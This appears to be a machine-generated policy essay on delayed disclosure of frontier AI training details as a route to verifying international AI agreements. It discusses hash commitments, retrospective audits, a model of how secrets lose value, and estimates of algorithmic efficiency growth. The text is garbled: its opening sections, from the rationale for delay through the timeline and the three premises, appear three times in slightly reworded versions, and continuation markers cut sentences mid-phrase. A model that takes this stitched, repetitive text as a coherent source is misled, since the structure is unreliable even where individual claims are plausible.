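# Delayed disclosure of frontier AI training details as a route to verification

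## Why delay is proposed for AI verification

Delayed disclosure is a proposed way to check whether the parties to an agreement on artificial intelligence have kept to it. A company or state trains its AI models in secret, waits for an agreed period, and then shows the other side how it trained them. Proponents hope that the secrets will be out of date by then.

Rival governments may want rules for the largest AI projects, such as a limit on their size or a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities before release. A government that follows such rules while its rival breaks them puts itself at a disadvantage, so each will want to check on the other. But the most informative checks expose how a developer builds its models, knowledge that developers guard closely. Delayed disclosure is proposed as a response to this problem. The inspected party is the developer or state whose AI work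 is examined, and the verifier is the rival state, international body or auditor that examines it.

Arms-control negotiators have met the same difficulty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while the United States was asking for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were useful, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The talks on a comprehensive ban failed, and the treaty the two sides signed that year did not ban underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive checking. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) gives the Biological Weapons Convention as another case. The convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective checks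 would have meant collecting information on civilian biotechnology firms, perhaps including their trade secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more hopeful. It argues that the right preparations would reduce the secrecy problems of inspecting AI chips to a level that nuclear negotiators were able to manage.

### What a training run is, and what it leaves to hide

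A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, which are useless before training. In a training run, specialised chips process an enormous amount of text or other data and adjust the numbers step by step until the model's outputs improve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a training run large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. The final numbers are called the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model.

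Delayed disclosure applies to the training details, which are the know-how behind the weights, but not to the weights themselves. These details include the architecture, which determines how the model uses its weights to turn an input into an output; the data, including what the developer collected, how it cleaned the material and in what proportions it mixed it; the training recipe, which is the order of the training stages and the settings for each; and the efficiency methods, which get the same result with fewer chips or in less time. A rival that learned all of this still could not run the model, and would need its own chips and months of computing to produce something similar. But it could skip the long series of experiments, many of them failures, by which the developer found out what works.

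### What the verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, say a verifier must establish both that every declared use of large-scale computing power complies with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

An inspected party could try to get away with a violation in four ways. It could lie about what it ran in a declared use, or describe the work honestly and hope that nobody notices the breach, as when it declares a dataset that happens to contain prohibited biological sequences. It could also leave the use undeclared and run it either on chips that the verifier knows about or in a secret data centre. If the verifier can rule out all four, no large violation remains, except perhaps one split into small pieces and spread among them. A sensible cheat will exploit the weakest check, so the regime is about as strong as that check.

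To make this checkable, owners and users of large clusters would have to make two kinds of declaration. A declaration of ownership would state which clusters of chips exist and who has them. A declaration of use would cover what the chips did, and in the framework of Baker and colleagues it would include the weights, the training and usage data and the training code. They consider the declaration of use far more sensitive. A competitor who obtained a full one could build a competing model or simply run a copy, which a list of data centres would not make possible.

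Declaring chip ownership is also sensitive, because an adversary could use the list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. Harack and colleagues are more concerned, because armed forces that see chips as central to their strength will not want to disclose where all of them are. They even sketch data centres in shipping containers whose location the verifier never learns. Still, a chip's location reveals less than a declaration of how the chip is used, which comes close to instructions for building the AI system.

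Checking compliance with even a narrow rule can reveal how AI is built. Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. To check whether a run stayed below that threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, the wiring between the chips, their rate of use, the network traffic and the training workload itself. From these it could also work out how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work. A rule about the content of training, such as a ban on certain data, would require even closer inspection.

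Delay can help only with declared uses and the records of known clusters, because somebody keeps those records and could hand them over later. It doesn't help with a hidden data centre, which the verifier would still have to find through satellites, chip registers, spies and whistleblowers.

### The usual answer does without delay

Most proposals in the technical literature use computation to try to resolve the dilemma. As a writer in Lawfare explains, one party runs a program on its private data and shows the other party the result, in a way that makes the other certain the right program ran on the right data. The data stays private. In the regime that Baker and colleagues describe, both sides would examine the test program beforehand, secure hardware would run it, and the output would be almost nothing but a verdict, perhaps a single pass or fail.

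Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a related procedure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. The verifier picks some entries and repeats the computations in a second data centre that both sides trust, to check whether the declared work gives the declared result. Once enough entries have passed, the inspected party can argue that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

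These methods do not work yet, at least against a determined state. If they did, nobody would need to wait for secrets to age. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and say that the great majority of the approaches they survey need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could circumvent the chip-based and device-based methods until engineers make substantial progress on them. Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that meets the ideal, though they think existing hardware would permit an approximation. Scher and Thiergart add that giving inspectors more physical access can often make up for missing technology, but more access again risks exposing secrets.

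Access to the actual training records, even old ones, also gives a verifier a chance of finding dangers that nobody had imagined. I think this is the best argument for delay. An automatic test can check only for what somebody thought of beforehand, and questionnaires have a similar limit. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes using questionnaires to assess the risks at several leading developers. Each question needed an obvious link to the risk in dispute. The evaluators could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail", so they had little chance of finding a danger they had not already imagined.

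## Why delay is proposed for AI verification

Delayed disclosure is a proposed way to check whether the parties to an agreement on artificial intelligence have kept to it. A company or state trains its AI models privately, waits for an agreed period, and then shows the other side how it trained them, in the hope that the secrets will have lost their value by then.

Delayed disclosure is meant to ease the conflict between verification and secrecy in any AI agreement between rivals. Governments may want rules for the largest AI projects, such as a limit on their size or a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities before release. A government that follows such rules while its rival breaks them puts itself at a disadvantage, so each will want to check on the other. But the most informative checks expose how a developer builds its models, which developers guard closely. The inspected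 party is the developer or state whose AI work is examined, and the verifier is the rival state, international body or auditor that examines it.

Arms-control negotiators have faced the same difficulty. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while the United States was asking for seven. Inspections were useful because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The talks failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checking. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the Biological Weapons Convention also has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective checks would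 have meant collecting information on civilian biotechnology firms, perhaps including their trade secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), however, argues that with the right preparations, the secrecy problems of inspecting AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators managed to handle.

### What a training run leaves to hide

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, which are useless at first. In a training run, specialised chips process an enormous amount of text or other data and adjust the numbers step by step until the model's outputs improve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls such work large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. The final numbers are called the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model.

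The training details are the know-how behind the weights. They include the architecture (how the weights combine to turn an input into an output), the data (what the developer collected, how it cleaned the material and in what proportions it mixed it), the training recipe (the order of the stages and the settings for each), and the efficiency methods (ways to get the same result with fewer chips or in less time). A rival that learned all of this still could not run the model, and would need its own chips and months of computing to produce a similar one. It would, however, avoid the long series of experiments, many of them failures, by which the developer found out what works. Delayed disclosure applies to this know-how and does not release the weights.

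### What the verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, say a verifier must establish both that every declared use of large-scale computing power complies with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

The inspected party may lie about a declared use, or it may describe the work honestly and hope that nobody notices the breach, as when it declares a dataset that contains prohibited biological sequences. It may also hide an undeclared use, either on chips that the verifier knows about or in a data centre unknown to the verifier. If the verifier can rule out all four possibilities, no large violation remains, except perhaps one split into small pieces and spread among them. A sensible cheat will target the weakest check, so the regime is about as strong as that check.

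To make this checkable, owners and users of large clusters would have to make two kinds of declaration. A declaration of ownership would state which chip clusters exist and who has them. A declaration of use would state what the chips did and, in this framework, include the weights, the training and usage data and the training code. Baker and colleagues consider the declaration of use far more sensitive. A competitor with a full declaration of use could build a competing model or run a copy of the original, which a list of data centres would not allow.

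Declaring chip ownership is also sensitive, because an adversary could use the list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. Harack and colleagues are more concerned, since armed forces that see chips as central to their strength will not want to disclose every location. They even sketch data centres in shipping containers whose locations the verifier never learns. Still, a chip's location reveals less than a declaration of how the chip was used, which comes close to instructions for building the model.

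Checking compliance with even a narrow rule can expose those instructions to a verifier. Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. To check whether a run stayed under that limit, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, the wiring between chips, their utilisation rates, network traffic and the training workload itself. The monitor could also use this information to work out how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks lie and how a leading laboratory organises its work. A rule about the content of training, such as a ban on certain data, would require even closer inspection.

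Delay can help verifiers check only declared uses and the records of known clusters, because somebody keeps those records and could hand them over later. It is useless against a hidden data centre, because verifiers first have to find the building through chip registers, satellites, spies or whistleblowers.

### The usual answer does without delay

Most researchers try to avoid the dilemma through computation. As a writer in Lawfare explains, one party runs a program on its private data and shares only the result, and the other party can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. In the regime Baker and colleagues describe, both sides would examine the test program beforehand, and secure hardware would run it and output little more than a verdict, perhaps a single pass or fail.

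*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a related procedure. A data centre operator keeps a log of what the chips did. The verifier picks some entries and repeats those computations in a second data centre that both sides trust, to check whether the declared work gives the declared result. Once enough entries have passed, the inspected party can argue that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

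These methods do not yet work, at least against a determined state, so there is still a reason to wait until secrets become less sensitive. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and say that the great majority of the approaches they survey need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could circumvent the methods that rely on chips and monitoring devices until engineers make substantial progress on them. Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that meets the ideal, though they think existing hardware would permit an approximation. Inspectors with more physical access can often make up for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart point out, but more access again risks exposing secrets.

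Another reason to want the real records is that an automatic test checks only for what somebody thought of beforehand. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member of METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, describes using questionnaires to assess the risks at several leading developers. Each question needed an obvious link to the risk in dispute, so the evaluators could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail" and had little chance of finding a danger they had not already imagined. A verifier who can read the actual training records, even old ones, could find such a danger, and this may be the main attraction of waiting.

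### The timeline

Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments in a verification scheme: the inspected party acts, it gives the verifier a commitment about what it did, the verifier checks, and enforcement follows if necessary. A discussion of delay must also include the wait itself and distinguish the day the records open from the day the verifier reaches a conclusion. The dates below are invented and assume a three-month training run.

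| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The inspected party trains a model | Months 0 to 3 |
| Commitment | It gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of its records | Month 3 |
| Disclosure lag | The records stay with the inspected party | Months 3 to 15 |
| Disclosure or audit | The verifier reads the details, or tests the records without reading them | Month 15 |
| Finding | The verifier concludes that the run broke the rules | Month 17 |
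| Response | A penalty or countermeasure takes effect | Month 20 |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Altering the file changes the string, so a verifier who has held the hash since month 3 can tell in month 15 whether the records are the ones that existed in month 3. The parties also have to agree on when the lag starts. A developer chooses its architecture before the run begins, so a lag that counts from the last day of training keeps that choice secret for three months longer than the treaty text might suggest. In the example, the agreed lag is 12 months, but the response comes 17 months after the run ends, and the violator has had the use of the model all that time.

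Under delayed disclosure to a verifier, the inspected party gives the actual training details to the verifier alone when the lag ends. If the verifier is a rival state, it may be the recipient the inspected party fears most.

Delayed publication gives the details to everyone, so far more people can look for violations, and a cheat cannot predict what analyses they will run. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, makes this argument for immediate publication in its *AI 2040 transparency plan*, and much of the benefit would remain if publication were delayed. The drawback is that countries and groups outside the agreement also learn the methods.

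In a retrospective audit, the verifier checks records of past activity and may never see their contents. *If you can't trust then verify* describes such a scheme for the outputs of a running model, though not for training. Only hashes leave the site. The operator keeps the underlying files for an agreed period, with a rough description of each. The verifier picks an output to audit thousands of times a day, and because the verifier always chooses, the operator cannot tell in advance which files will be audited.

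These arrangements depend to very different degrees on secrets losing their value with age. Publishing the details without much loss means waiting until they have lost their value to every possible user. Disclosing them to a single verifier means waiting only until they have lost their value to that verifier and to anyone it might tell. An audit that reveals nothing requires no such wait, though the parties might still delay it because checking in real time is beyond the available technology or because they prefer to do the checking in a special facility.

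### Three premises

The argument for waiting runs as follows:

1. The training details lose their value fast.
2. The evidence of a violation survives the wait.
3. A late finding still deters.

If all three hold, the inspected party can open its records after the lag without losing much, and the verifier loses little by waiting.

The premise about value concerns how long a detail stays useful before others supersede it or discover it for themselves. An average over all details is not enough to judge this, since a developer may care most about a few that last. Daley adds that the inspected party must consider what an adversary could infer from stored data using future systems. A record that is no longer useful for building a model might still reveal a lot about how a laboratory works, and adversaries could learn more from it as software improves.

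The inspected party holds the records throughout the delay, and if it has cheated, it has a strong incentive to alter them. A hash commitment exposes changes made after the hash was computed, but it does not reveal whether a log was falsified beforehand. The verifier therefore still needs an independent way to confirm that the run took place as described.

The premise about deterrence looks the most doubtful. Daley objects that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", and he wants monitoring during training instead. How much late detection matters depends on breakout time, the time a violator needs to turn a violation into an advantage that others can no longer reverse. The time to respond may also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which the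 time available to act on a rival's secret advance depends on how long the follower needs to catch up, and this catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 over two years. Fast progress in AI would mean that developers lose little by revealing old secrets, but it could also let a violator get far ahead sooner, so the first and third premises may be hard to satisfy together.

### How developed the proposal is

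The argument for delayed disclosure is hardly developed. Its three premises have to be pieced together from remarks made for other purposes, and a detailed plan for delayed disclosure between states is hard to find.

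## Why delay is proposed for AI verification

Delayed disclosure is a proposed way of checking whether the parties to an agreement on artificial intelligence have kept to it. A company or state trains its AI models in secret, waits for an agreed period, and then shows the other side how it trained them. Proponents hope that the secrets will be out of date by then.

Governments may want rules for the largest AI projects, such as a limit on their size or a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities before release. A government that keeps such rules while its rival breaks them puts itself at a disadvantage, so each will want to check on the other. But the most informative checks expose how a developer builds its models, which developers guard closely. Delayed disclosure is a response to this difficulty, which affects any AI agreement between rivals. The inspected party is the developer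 or state whose AI work is examined, and the verifier is the rival state, international body or auditor that examines it.

Arms-control negotiators have met the same difficulty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while the United States was asking for seven. Inspections were useful because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The talks on a comprehensive ban failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive checking. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give the Biological Weapons Convention as another case. It has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective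 checks would have meant collecting information on civilian biotechnology firms, perhaps including their trade secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more hopeful, arguing that the right preparations would reduce the secrecy problems of inspecting AI chips to a level that nuclear negotiators proved able to manage.

### What a training run leaves to hide

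A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers that are useless before training. In a training run, specialised chips process an enormous amount of text or other data and adjust the numbers step by step until the model's outputs improve. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call training large-scale when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. The resulting numbers are called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model.

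Delayed disclosure covers the training details, which are the know-how behind the weights, but not the weights themselves. The details include the architecture (how the model's numbers combine to turn an input into an output), the data (what the developer collected, how it cleaned the material, and in what proportions it mixed it), the training recipe (the order of the stages and the settings for each), and the efficiency methods (ways to get the same result with fewer chips or in less time). A rival who learned all of this still could not run the model, and would need its own chips and months of computing to produce something similar. But it would avoid the long series of experiments, many of them failures, by which the developer found out what works.

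### What the verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, say a verifier must establish both that every declared use of large-scale computing power complies with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

An inspected party could commit a violation in four ways. It could lie about what it ran in a declared use, or describe the work honestly and hope that nobody notices the violation, as when a declared dataset contains prohibited biological sequences. It could also run undeclared work, either on chips that the verifier knows about or in a data centre that it does not. If the verifier can rule out all four, no large violation remains, except perhaps one split into small pieces and spread among them. A sensible cheat will target the weakest check, so the regime is about as strong as that check.

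To make this checkable, owners and users of large clusters would have to make two kinds of declaration. A declaration of ownership would cover which clusters of chips exist and who has them. A declaration of use would cover what the chips did, and in this framework it would include the weights, the training and usage data, and the training code. Baker and colleagues consider the declaration of use far more sensitive. With a full declaration of use, a competitor could build a competing model or simply run a copy, which a list of data centres would not allow.

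Declaring chip ownership is also sensitive, because an adversary could use the list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. Harack and colleagues are more concerned, because armed forces that see chips as central to their strength will not want to disclose the location of all of them. They even sketch data centres in shipping containers whose locations the verifier never learns. Still, declaring how chips are used reveals more than declaring where they are, because it comes close to giving instructions for building the model.

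Checking even a narrow rule can lead a verifier to examine those instructions. Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. To find out whether a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, the wiring between the chips, their rate of use, the network traffic and the training workload itself. The monitor could also use this information to work out how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work. A rule about the content of training, such as a ban on certain data, would require even closer inspection.

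Delayed disclosure can help verify only declared uses and the records of known clusters, because somebody keeps those records and could hand them over later. It doesn't help with a hidden data centre, which the verifier first has to find through chip registers, satellites, spies or whistleblowers.

### The usual answer does without delay

Most researchers try to escape the dilemma by computation. As a Lawfare article explains, one party runs a program on its private data and shows the other the result, in a way that lets the other be certain the right program ran on the right data without seeing that data. In the regime that Baker and colleagues describe, both sides would examine the test program beforehand, secure hardware would run it, and the output would be little more than a verdict, perhaps a single pass or fail.

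*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a related procedure in which the operator of a data centre keeps a register of what the chips did. The verifier picks some entries and repeats those computations in a second data centre that both sides trust, to check whether they give the declared results. Once enough entries have passed, the inspected party can argue that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

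These methods do not yet work, at least against a determined state, so there is still a reason to wait for secrets to age. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and say that the great majority of the approaches they survey need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could circumvent the methods that rely on chips and monitoring devices until engineers make substantial progress on them. Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that meets the ideal, though they think existing hardware would permit an approximation. Scher and Thiergart point out that giving inspectors more physical access can often make up for missing technology, but more access again risks exposing secrets.

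Another reason to wait for the real training records, perhaps the main one, is that a verifier who reads them might find a danger nobody had imagined, even if the records are old. An automatic test checks only for things somebody thought of beforehand. Questionnaires can have a similar limit. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI systems from outside the companies, describes assessing the risks at several leading developers by questionnaire. Each question needed an obvious link to the risk in dispute, so the evaluators could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail" and had little chance of coming across a danger they had not already imagined.

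### The timeline

Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments in a verification scheme: the inspected party acts, it gives the verifier a commitment about what it did, the verifier checks, and enforcement follows if necessary. A discussion of delay also has to include the wait itself and separate the day the records open from the day the verifier reaches a conclusion. The dates below are invented and assume a three-month training run.

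| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The inspected party trains a model | Months 0 to 3 |
| Commitment | It gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of its records | Month 3 |
| Disclosure lag | The records stay with the inspected party | Months 3 to 15 |
| Disclosure or audit | The verifier reads the details, or tests the records without reading them | Month 15 |
| Finding | The verifier concludes that the run broke the rules | Month 17 |
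| Response | A penalty or countermeasure takes effect | Month 20 |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Altering the file changes the string, so a verifier who has held the hash since month 3 can tell in month 15 whether the records have changed. The parties also have to agree on when the lag begins. A developer chooses its architecture before the run begins, so a lag counted from the last day of training keeps that choice secret for at least three months longer than the agreed figure. In the example, the lag is 12 months, but the response comes 17 months after the run ends, and the violator has the use of the model throughout that time.

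Under delayed disclosure to a verifier, the inspected party gives the training details themselves to the verifier alone when the delay ends. If the verifier is a rival state, it may be the recipient the inspected party fears most.

Delayed publication gives everyone the details, so far more people can look for violations, and a cheat cannot predict what analyses they will run. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, makes this argument for immediate publication in its *AI 2040 transparency plan*, but some of the benefit would remain if publication were delayed. However, countries and groups outside the agreement would also learn the methods.

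In a retrospective audit, the verifier checks records of past activity and may never see their contents. *If you can't trust then verify* describes such a scheme for the outputs of a running model, not for training. Only hashes leave the site. The operator keeps the underlying files and a rough description of each for an agreed period. Thousands of times a day, the verifier names an output to audit. Because the verifier always chooses, the operator cannot tell in advance which files will be audited.

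These arrangements depend to very different degrees on secrets losing their value over time. Publication does little harm only once the details have lost their value to every possible user. Disclosure to a single verifier does little harm once the details have lost their value to that verifier and anyone it might tell. An audit that reveals nothing doesn't require the secrets to lose value, but the parties might still delay it because real-time checking is beyond the available technology or because they prefer to check in a special facility.

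### Three premises

The argument for waiting runs as follows:

1. The training details lose their value fast.
2. The evidence of a violation survives the wait.
3. A late finding still deters.

If all three hold, the inspected party can open its records after the delay with little harm to itself, and the verifier loses little by waiting.

The premise about value concerns how long a training detail stays valuable before others supersede it or discover it themselves. An average over all details is not enough to assess this, since a developer may care most about a few that stay valuable for longer. Daley adds that the inspected party must consider what an adversary could infer from stored data using future systems. A record that is no longer useful for training a model might still show a good deal about how a laboratory works, and better software could extract more from it as it ages.

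The inspected party holds the records throughout the delay, and if it has cheated, it has a strong reason to change them. A hash commitment exposes changes made after the hash was computed, but it can't reveal that a log was falsified beforehand, so the verifier still needs an independent way to confirm that the run took place as described.

The premise about deterrence looks the most doubtful. Daley objects that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", and he wants monitoring during training instead. How much that matters depends on breakout time, the time a violator needs to gain an advantage that others can no longer reverse. The time to respond may also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which the time available to act on a rival's secret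 advance depends on how long the follower needs to catch up, and that catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 over two years. Fast progress in AI would mean that developers lose little by revealing old secrets, but it could also let a violator pull away sooner, so the first premise and the third may be hard to satisfy together.

### How developed the proposal is

Delayed disclosure between states has hardly been developed as a proposal. A detailed plan is hard to find, and the argument above has to be pieced together from remarks that people made for other purposes.

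The closest thing to a proposal is a short passage on timing by Harack and colleagues. They write that the verifier would generally prefer short delays, so that a violation cannot continue for long. The inspected party might prefer longer ones, because keeping its compliance data in escrow until a later check eases its security concerns. They add that both sides might want faster checks, since cooperation is more stable when each can quickly detect and respond to the other's cheating. The passage includes no figure for the delay and no claim that training details lose value with time, which is the premise on which a delayed handover would do little harm to the inspected party. Elsewhere they note that an inspected party could, in theory, prove its compliance by publishing the relevant data, if it found that politically acceptable. A long enough delay might make publication acceptable, but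 they do not suggest this.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends making nearly all AI research public with almost no delay, apart from the weights, some of the data and some of the training settings. It is a supplement to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development and make it safe. Among the decisions that AI projects face, it lists who gets to know about experiments and training runs, and "with what latency". It compares its recommendation with three alternatives. The first keeps research inside a secured site. Only partly redacted reports, weights bound for the data centres that run the models, and the researchers themselves may leave, and the team expects methods to get out mainly with the researchers. The second is stricter and confines researchers and auditors to the site to keep the methods in. The third bans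 research that needs large amounts of computing power. None of the four options includes a waiting period. The team prefers openness because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects, and it accepts that those projects would pick up many of the methods.

The METR staff member writing in Planned Obsolescence would welcome such openness but does not expect it, because it would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and give up a large part of the United States' lead over China. Delay is an obvious answer to both objections if the secrets lose their value over time, but the post discusses more limited third-party audits instead.

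The *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates very roughly that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47% if reports are redacted but researchers come and go, and 14% if everyone is confined to the site. It doesn't estimate how long the leaks would take. The plan invites security experts to make more detailed forecasts, including over what period the methods would leak, and anyone setting a disclosure lag would need the same information.

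## What it means for a training secret to lose value

The value of keeping a training detail secret is the advantage that a particular holder would lose if a particular recipient learned it on a particular date. The same detail can therefore be out of date as a secret from one recipient and still be worth keeping from another. Suppose a developer has found a way of cleaning data that lets it train equally good models with half the computing power. If a close rival with as many chips learned the method today, the developer could lose its lead. If a university laboratory with a few dozen chips learned it, the developer would lose almost nothing. If the rival had already worked out the same method, the developer would lose nothing by disclosing it to that rival.

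### Supersession and rediscovery

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report on protecting AI know-how from theft, gives the most useful definition of shelf life. Shelf life is how long an insight will remain "differentially valuable", meaning valuable to those who have it because others do not. It ends when something better supersedes the insight or another party discovers it independently. According to the report, some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years. The report does not sort particular insights into these groups or try to quantify how much an insight's owner would lose if it were stolen.

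The transformer and the Kaplan rule show the difference between rediscovery and supersession. Google researchers published the transformer architecture in 2017, and nothing has superseded it, since today's language models still use it. It has no value as a secret only because everyone has it. By contrast, the Kaplan rule, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, was a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Two years later, DeepMind researchers showed that it allotted too little to data, and what became known as the Chinchilla rule superseded it. A laboratory that had kept the Kaplan rule secret until then would have lost nothing by revealing it to anyone who knew the Chinchilla rule, even a rival that had never heard of the Kaplan rule.

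How soon others rediscover a method depends partly on what they can see from outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders easily noticed the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, so rivals would have to find it through their own experiments.

### A simple model of decay

Suppose that in any month there is a constant chance that the recipient gets a better method, one that makes the secret useless to it, and a separate constant chance that it discovers the secret itself. Either event ends the secret's value. The expected value then falls exponentially, at the sum of the two rates:

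V(t) = V(0) × e^(−(s + r)t)

Here V(0) is the value at the start, t is the time in months, s is the rate of supersession and r is the rate of rediscovery. If supersession alone would halve the value in 8 months and rediscovery alone in 12, the combined half-life is 1 / (1/8 + 1/12), or 4.8 months. About 42% of the value is then left after 6 months, 18% after 12 and 3% after 24. The 8-month and 12-month inputs are illustrative, not measurements.

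Each event that would end a secret's value has either happened or not. A figure of 18% after a year therefore means that about 18 in 100 such secrets still have all their value and the rest have none. A developer that discloses 100 of them at that point gives away about 18 that are still valuable, and it may not know which ones.

The calculation also treats all secrets alike, although some may keep their value for weeks and others for years. Suppose half the total value lies in details with a half-life of 2 months and half in details with a half-life of 24 months. After 6 months, 48% of the value would remain, the same as if all the details had a half-life of a little under 6 months. Extrapolating from that single half-life would predict 23% after a year, but 36% would remain, nearly all of it in the durable details. Extrapolating from a rapid early fall can therefore overstate how much a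 longer lag would achieve.

Some details may have no expiry at all, and the model can allow for them with a floor, F:

V(t) = F + (V(0) − F) × e^(−(s + r)t)

If a fifth of a training secret's original value never decays and the rest has the half-life of 4.8 months, 54% is left after 6 months and 34% after 12. A developer willing to disclose once the value has fallen to a tenth of the original would have to wait about 16 months if all of it decayed at that rate. If a fifth never decays, no delay would be long enough, and the developer would have to withhold the details that keep their value or restrict who sees them.

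The holder also benefits from the time the recipient needs for its own training run. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts this at perhaps three months. If the recipient learns a method at month 12 and finishes its run at month 15, the 18% in the example without a floor will have shrunk to about 11% before the recipient has a model trained with the method. The delay is shorter for methods that developers apply after the main training run, because those are often cheap and quick to adopt.

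### How fast training methods improve

The usual evidence that training secrets lose value quickly is the growth of algorithmic efficiency. As methods and data improve, developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. If efficiency triples each year, a developer can reach last year's level with a third of the computing power. A secret method that halves the computing power needed gives its holder a head start, but general progress will bring everyone else the same saving after about 7.6 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 3). If efficiency grows sixfold a year, this takes about 4.6 months.

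The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation relating a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the date. It estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.7 times a year, which people commonly round up to three. Pooling the ten versions of the equation that predicted best gave a similar median of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

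They warn that their method cannot reliably measure progress over short periods or the value of a particular innovation. Negotiators would need both measurements to choose between a 6-month and a 12-month lag for a particular set of training methods.

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 standard tests. To estimate how much capability rises with computing power alone, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They attributed the remaining improvement among the most capable models to better methods and data. Their central estimate was a sixfold gain a year, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama family they use. Llama 2 implies a fourfold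 gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain, a difference they could not explain.

Other approaches widen the range further. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations, extrapolated to the scale of large ones, and estimated progress of 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks which model has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. Its figure of 60 is an average across levels, which the author weighted by judgement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

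| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Time for general progress to match a twofold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 11.2 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months |
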